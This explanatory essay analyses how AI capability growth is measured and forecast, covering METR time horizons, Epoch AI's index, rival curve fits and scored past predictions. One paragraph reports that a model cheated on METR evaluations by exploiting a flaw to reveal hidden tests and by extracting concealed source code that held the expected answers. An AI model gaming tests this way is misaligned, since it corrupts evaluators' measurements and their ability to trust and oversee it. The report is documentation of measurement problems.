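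In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured many models. The table gives the new estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5, with METR's 95% confidence intervals, followed by two later models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
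| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Among the values up to Opus 4.5, those for the recent models are somewhat too high. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Even a 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, or about eight doublings.

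### How one record gives three shapes

METR's curve and Epoch AI's formula are nearly the same equation. Both predict success from the gap between a model's capability and a task's difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR uses the logarithm of the time people take to complete the task. If the two methods track the same underlying progress, Epoch AI's index should rise linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Linear growth in the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

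When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point increase went with roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. The table assumes that this relationship holds exactly, that the index rises 14 points a year from 130, and that GPT-5's index score of 150 corresponds to its horizon of 214 minutes. It shows how the same imaginary series of models would then do on all three measures. The benchmark results use Epoch AI's difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI.

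| Time elapsed | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 4% | 13 minutes |
| 6 months | 137 | 15% | 35 minutes |
| 1 year | 144 | 43% | 1.6 hours |
| 18 months | 151 | 76% | 4.1 hours |
| 2 years | 158 | 93% | 10.8 hours |
| 30 months | 165 | 98% | 28.5 hours |

The index gains 7 points every half-year. The benchmark score gains 11 points in the first half-year, 33 in the third and 5 in the last. The time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 each half-year. All three columns rank the models in the same order and describe the same progress. They differ because they use different scales, and changing the scale can turn a straight line into almost any rising curve without changing the order of the models.

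Even on a single benchmark, the same results can level off when reported as the percentage solved but grow exponentially when reported as odds, the ratio of successes to failures. In the table, the odds multiply by 4.4 every half-year, rising from about 1:25 to 60:1.

Actual results diverge in the same way. From the beginning of April to August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64% to 75%, an increase of about a sixth. Over the same months, the longest time horizon more than tripled, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

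Epoch AI's rule of thumb has also held up fairly well. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, which by the rule means 3.4 doublings and a horizon of about 38 hours. METR published new measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra can complete tasks of about one working week. The rule is less accurate at the bottom of the scale, where it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about seven and a half minutes, twice what METR measured. These comparisons are also not quite independent tests of the rule, because METR's horizons are among the many results used to calculate the index, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows.

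### Which scale has practical meaning

Encryption offers a similar choice of scale. In forecasts from the 1990s, key lengths in bits rose linearly, while the number of possible keys rose exponentially. This caused no confusion because everyone cared about the attacker's cost, which is proportional to the number of possible keys. To say that AI capability itself grows exponentially, we would need a measure that serves the same purpose as the attacker's cost.

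Of these measures, the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, comes closest to having a meaningful unit. An index point has no meaning outside the index, and a benchmark percentage depends on which problems the benchmark includes, but an hour of skilled work has a price. A company that pays an engineer by the hour saves twice as much when a model completes an eight-hour task as when it completes a four-hour one. Exponential growth in the time horizon is therefore growth in something people can value, though a doubling doesn't show that the model has twice the ability.

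A percentage can also be the right measure if the benchmark's tasks are the ones a user needs done. A firm that wants software to answer its customers' questions cares about the share the software answers correctly, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

How reliable the work has to be also matters. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with these systems all along. The required success rate does make a large difference. METR's original time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending a logistic curve through those two points suggests that GPT-5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR would not publish the 99% figure. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take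 many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring higher reliability lowers the growth curve without obviously changing its shape.

METR's tasks also differ from real work. METR chooses tasks that need little background knowledge and that a program can mark, and it compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no coordination with other people or AI systems, they seldom require economy with a limited resource, and very few of them penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR doesn't claim that a model with an eight-hour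 horizon would automate anyone's job, and it reports that success drops substantially when people judge all of a model's work instead of running automatic tests on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work is thus about three hours at most, less than a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

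Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from figures like these that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The evidence that AI can do less than benchmarks suggest is strong, but the evidence that its capabilities are also growing more slowly is weaker, because it covers only four months at one company. OpenAI also mentions that its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

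METR has measured exponential growth in the length (or "time horizon") of self-contained, mostly technical tasks that models complete half the time. It has also found exponential trends in other kinds of work, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "AI capability grows exponentially" is too broad a statement for this evidence.

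### Where the measurements fail

METR measures the time horizon least well for the strongest models, where it is most useful. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. A month later METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

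With so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. If its success rate falls to 50% after two more doublings of task length, its horizon is 16 hours, but if the fall takes three doublings, its horizon is 32 hours. Only testing on tasks longer than a day could show which is right. This sensitivity to the slope is why an estimate of 12 hours can have an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and why METR's small correction in March changed the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones.

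The choice of tasks also affects measurements of shorter time horizons. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that exploited a flaw to reveal the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on this choice, and no option is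 clearly right. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating, and leaving it out discards the tasks on which the model cheated, which may well be the hardest.

METR has responded partly by moving away from a single number. In September, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tests, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none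 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks therefore let METR once again measure performance on work that a program can check, but it has no comparable measure of judgment.

The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, but its testers lack the background an employee would have, which makes tasks look longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

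The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart shifts but keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled testers, because the long tasks would then seem shorter than they would be for the testers who did the easy ones. He could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

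## Fitting a curve to the AI record

The doubling time is steadier than any single model's time horizon, but it still varies with the years we include. A forecast also depends on which curve we assume.

### Doubling times from different starting dates

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, using only models that set a record when they came out. The table gives its results from January 2026, with confidence intervals where METR published them. The last column extends each new trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

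| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The same record therefore supports forecasts from half a working week to more than two working weeks. Even the trend since 2023 alone gives an interval of 26 to 57 hours.

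The starting date matters partly because progress was uneven, and a trend that starts at the end of a flat stretch will be faster than one that starts before it. METR measured time horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for the versions of GPT-4 released in March and November 2023. From the March version to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 151 days on average. From the November version, it doubled every 116 days, because almost the same rise took eight months less.

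The tasks matter too. METR's switch to its larger task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the results on individual tasks and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. On his site *Old/New*, Poleg gives METR's own later figures as about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

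### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

If growth were exactly exponential, the doubling time would be the same in every window, apart from noise. It is shorter in recent windows, which suggests that progress sped up. Epoch AI looked for a speedup in its capabilities index, where a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

The analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set records. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The break fit best at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four.

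Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each extra parameter and are lower for better models. Using two lines instead of one lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which is moderate evidence for a break. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random samples drawn from the data, and two lines scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The date of the break was much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

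These checks don't fully resolve the concern that Epoch AI chose the break after seeing the data. A search over 5,000 dates will find some bend even in random noise, and the usual penalties count the chosen date as only one extra parameter. A stricter test would be to generate many artificial records from a straight line with the same scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an equally convincing break. Resampling the real record only tests whether the break depends on a few particular models.

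The top score in Epoch AI's data rose by thirteen points, from 154 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026. At the old rate it would have risen by between six and seven points in that time, and at the new rate by about twelve. This is better evidence of a lasting speed-up than the original fit, because nobody could have chosen the break to suit a model that didn't exist yet.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the same principle to older data. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. The records were the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

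The first three had accelerated. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This fit relies on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before they appeared.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend harder to detect. The three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

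### Whether the doubling time is still shrinking

With a single break, growth would still be exponential before and after it. Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the evidence for this is weaker. In Epoch AI's comparison, several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

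Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's method, writes for METR (2026) that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon. It could complete most tasks of any length that people can complete, so its success rate would never fall to 50%. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the doubling time must shrink at some point if AI is to become fully general, though the argument doesn't establish when. Kwa notes that in a model by AI Futures, a forecasting group, different assumptions about this shrinkage move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

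The time horizon could also rise sharply without any sudden gain in ability. If month-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement would quadruple the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's existing data, difficulty for AI hardly increases with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They warn that difficulty may also level off or rise steeply beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

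METR's published chart mostly hides the flat stretch because METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight line may therefore be a better record of steady growth in ability than of exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend on METR's chart.

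The newest measurements show no clear sign that the doubling time is still shrinking. If GPT-6 Astra's reported working week means 40 hours, the time horizon has doubled every 97 days since Opus 4.5, close to the 89-day trend since 2024. But if either model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time could be between 72 and 148 days. METR also measured the two models on different sets of tasks, which adds uncertainty.

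### The logistic objection

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay, makes the general case against extrapolating any of these trends. Bacteria multiply exponentially until they fill the dish, and the essay argues that AI will likewise level off near the limit of human knowledge. A commenter agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to level off far above human ability.

To see how soon data could reveal a ceiling, we can rewrite the logistic formula in terms of its midpoint *m*, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling *L*. With an initial doubling time *T*, its value at time *t* is

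*L* / (1 + 2^(−(*t* − *m*)/*T*))

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential *L* × 2^((*t* − *m*)/*T*) equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below.

Kwa says that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The two curves differ by at most a factor of two until the midpoint. If the true ceiling is a working month (167 hours), a model with a 40-hour horizon would be only 24% below the exponential. Data from many models could reveal a somewhat smaller gap than data from one could, but only if we already knew the exponential's exact slope.

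The curves separate quickly after the midpoint. The exponential is three times as high as the logistic after one initial doubling time, and five times as high after two. If the initial doubling time were four months, we would probably notice the difference within a year of the midpoint.

A logistic curve's current doubling time also lengthens from the start. It is already 11% longer than *T* at 10% of the ceiling, and twice as long as *T* at the midpoint. In METR's record, doubling times have become shorter in more recent years, so a single logistic curve fits the whole record poorly. Several curves in succession could fit better, if a new technology takes off each time an older one levels off.

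### A logistic curve for METR's data

METR's original paper also fitted a logistic curve and put the midpoint far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. The best models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old tasks. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

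Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential when we measure errors in minutes, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But squared errors in minutes give almost all the weight to the newest models. A five-minute error on GPT-5's 138 minutes counts the same as one on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, although the first is an error of 4% and the second is over 90%. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so that equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits in minutes is unfair.

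Later models quickly passed the implied ceiling. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fitted data, and METR first measured it at 289 minutes. That result alone could have been an error, since its confidence interval reached down to 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview in April at 16 hours or more. METR's change of tasks explains only a little of this. If the ceiling rose by as much as GPT-5's horizon did under the new tasks, it would still be about five hours.

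Ge and colleagues also suggest that growth might have become linear. Between September 2024 and November 2025, the record rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 11 minutes a month. At that rate, the record would have been under four hours in April 2026, less than a quarter of what METR measured.

Their more elaborate model multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for what reasoning adds. They put the midpoint for basic abilities at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They also prove that multiplying several identical, evenly spaced logistic curves gives growth that continues through each midpoint but slows each time, then stops after the last. On this account, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

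This second model was meant to stay close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives six to seven hours for July. The reasoning part can at most double after its midpoint, so the ceiling would be around 13 hours if basic abilities had nearly levelled off by then. Mythos Preview passed that ceiling in April, and Astra's reported working week is about three times as long.

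A logistic curve could still fit the past data if someone moved its midpoint to a later date or added a third component for whatever improved the models of 2026. Needing either change would show how weakly the fitted midpoint constrained the future. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, which remains true even though their own curve failed. They did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast.

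### Objections to the sample

All these fits depend on a small set of tasks and models. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models. Solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon, and a developer could train a model on similar problems. METR's January update more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. That reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, still a wide margin.

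At the short end of the scale, Witkin notes that 66 of the original 170 tasks are single steps that take people at most 30 seconds. The earliest points on the chart depend on them. Kwa concedes that these tasks are of lower quality than some existing benchmarks, but says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. As a rough check, a line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 163 days if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 196 days if it was three seconds. The choice affects the exact rate, but not whether growth is roughly exponential.

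Estimated human times are a more serious problem. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a comment on Moss's article, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

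Kwa says that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the trend. But he credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in the times for long tasks, most of which are estimates, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, METR put GPT-4o at five minutes in May 2024 and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025, which is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. If the long tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, there were only five doublings, or one every 112 days. Growth would still be fast, but much closer to the longer-term trend.

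The same uncertainty affects estimates of reliability. Moss calculated that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long, because a few unusually hard tasks pull down the average for their length. Barry built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty. This disagreement affects the estimated length of the horizons much more than their growth rate.

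The number of models is also small. METR's new trend uses 11 record-setting models, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, its first estimate of a faster pace in 2024 used six. Testing each model several times adds less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happens 83% of the time.

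Published ranges can leave out some of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects METR's trend forward and gets its range by resampling the models 10,000 times. The paper acknowledges that this range doesn't include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours. Those measurements are unreliable, but they could best show whether growth is levelling off or speeding up.

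### Capability, efficiency and inputs

Other AI trends also have short doubling times, but many of them do not measure capability. O'Neill and colleagues group several of these trends under the heading of exponential growth in "AI model capabilities".

| Quantity | Trend | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task a model completes at 80% success | Doubles every 7 months | Capability |
| Smallest model that can solve a given difficult problem | Halves every 3 months | Efficiency |
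| Computing power used to train leading models | Doubles every 5 to 6 months | Input |

The smallest model that can do a given job could keep shrinking even if the best models stopped improving. Developers buy computing power, so it is an input to AI development, like the investment that O'Neill and colleagues also include. Only the first of these three trends directly supports the claim that AI capability grows exponentially, and it is also the slowest.

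O'Neill and colleagues extend that trend to 2030 and get models 200 times as capable as GPT-5, if we measure capability by task length. With a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the same calculation gives a factor of about 10,000. METR's record supports both doubling times, so the result varies about fiftyfold depending on which one we use.

### Four curves through the same data

Moss tested how well METR's data can identify the shape of growth. He modelled ability over time in four ways: with a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), two curves that can bend upwards, and one that levels off. All four fitted the January 2026 data about equally well. The table shows when the first three would reach horizons of one working month and 125 years of work, with 95% ranges.

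| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but he could infer essentially nothing about that date from the data.

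Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and guessed that some of these curves would fit the earlier years badly. He expected the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law to fit best. Moss added the older models and still found almost no difference in fit, though none of the smooth curves matched a visible kink in the record well.

Measurements since then rule out linear growth in hours and a ceiling of a few hours on METR's tasks. Together with Epoch AI's index, they also make it likely that progress on technical, easily checked work sped up in 2023 or 2024. They can't show whether that was a single change of pace or part of a continuing acceleration, and they don't rule out a ceiling as low as one working month. To tell these possibilities apart, METR would need reliable measurements on tasks that take people weeks, which would mean paying people to do them.

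## Checking forecasts of AI progress against what happened

Moss's curves all fit the same past data but gave different predictions, so a good fit is weak evidence that anyone can predict AI progress. Forecasts that people wrote down before they knew the outcome are a better test.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a fixed measure and date, a stated range, and the actual result. "AI will get much better at mathematics" is too vague to score. A usable version would give a range that the forecaster is 80% sure will contain the highest score any model reaches on a named benchmark, under stated rules, by 30 June 2023.

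If someone gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the actual result. A forecaster whose ranges contain the result only half the time is overconfident. We can also check the percentile of the forecast at which a result fell. A result at the 50th percentile is in the middle of what the forecaster considered possible, while one at the 99th is higher than almost anything the forecaster expected.

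For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people. The median forecasts were 60% that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, 65% for its models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show how much one confident mistake can raise the score.

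The survey had a fourth question of this kind, about persuasion, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped that category. Other questions are ambiguous. In January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided she had been wrong, but when she checked, the answer was less clear than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

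A question can also restrict the answers too much. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* criticises a survey that asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for those who thought none of the three descriptions fitted.

### Extending the trend line

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the past trend. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 1 hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months after it, or 1.6 doublings, so the trend implied a horizon of just over 3 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long, and the bottom of its confidence interval, 5 hours, was also above the forecast.

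The next model, Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was at least as far from the trend. The trend implied just under four hours, and METR measured at least 16. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours.

Some of the gap arises because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, and the seven-month trend was based on the old set. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports an increase of only 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If they also raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, it would have been nearly eight hours on the old tasks, still more than twice the forecast.

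Even when growth is exactly exponential, an error in the assumed growth rate makes a forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. If a quantity doubles every four months but the forecaster assumes every seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year, 6 after two and 14 after three.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when advanced AI would arrive underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much developers would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she assumed that training methods would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Her rate came mainly from one paper about progress on an easier, older task,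 and she had said she was least sure about this part of the forecast.

METR's report contained a trend that would have given a better forecast. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), METR had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. Extending that trend gives a time horizon of 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR measured 12 hours. However, only six data points supported the faster trend, so a careful forecaster had good reason to prefer the longer record. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but there was no clear sign of this by November 2026.

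A forecast that adjusted the old trend upwards was also too low. In January 2026 the METR researcher forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the old trend implied slightly less than 20. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's reported working week means 40 hours, her figure was 40% too low. She also forecast a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Astra had reached 167 by September. The second error looks smaller partly because of the index's scale.

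A thirteen-year forecast of the time needed to search for a DES key, based on Moore's law, was off by less than a factor of two, which is equivalent to less than 18 months of progress. The seven-month doubling trend in AI time horizons would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027, so it fell 13 months behind actual progress in less than a year.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the record score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third tests whether systems can recognise actions in videos,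 and the fourth tests whether they can recognise objects in images altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. It reached that level three years early, almost entirely because of one system, Minerva, whose developers published their results on the day the question closed. Had they published a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

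The forecasters may not have tried hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could give on some questions. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record that Steinhardt paid separately. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

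Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2023) compares his own forecasts, published in July 2022, with those of several groups. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did. He ranked AI experts from a separate tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction), and Hypermind last.

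The superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, because they had not anticipated Minerva. By June 2023, the record was 69.6% under a rule against calculators. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, which that rule would exclude.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts and found that he had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. His success suggests that informed people can forecast benchmark results a year ahead, though two results are little evidence of lasting skill.

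### Panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the highest AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

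A reader pointed out that the test section had only 15 problems. The best four models at the time of the question had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was off by three. That is still a large miss in proportion, but on a test this small, a modest improvement can look like five years of progress.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are easier to interpret. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters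 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the median expert's forecast matched METR's old trend. The public's forecast proved too low within weeks. The other two forecasts were very likely too low as well, since GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon at 50% success is a working week.

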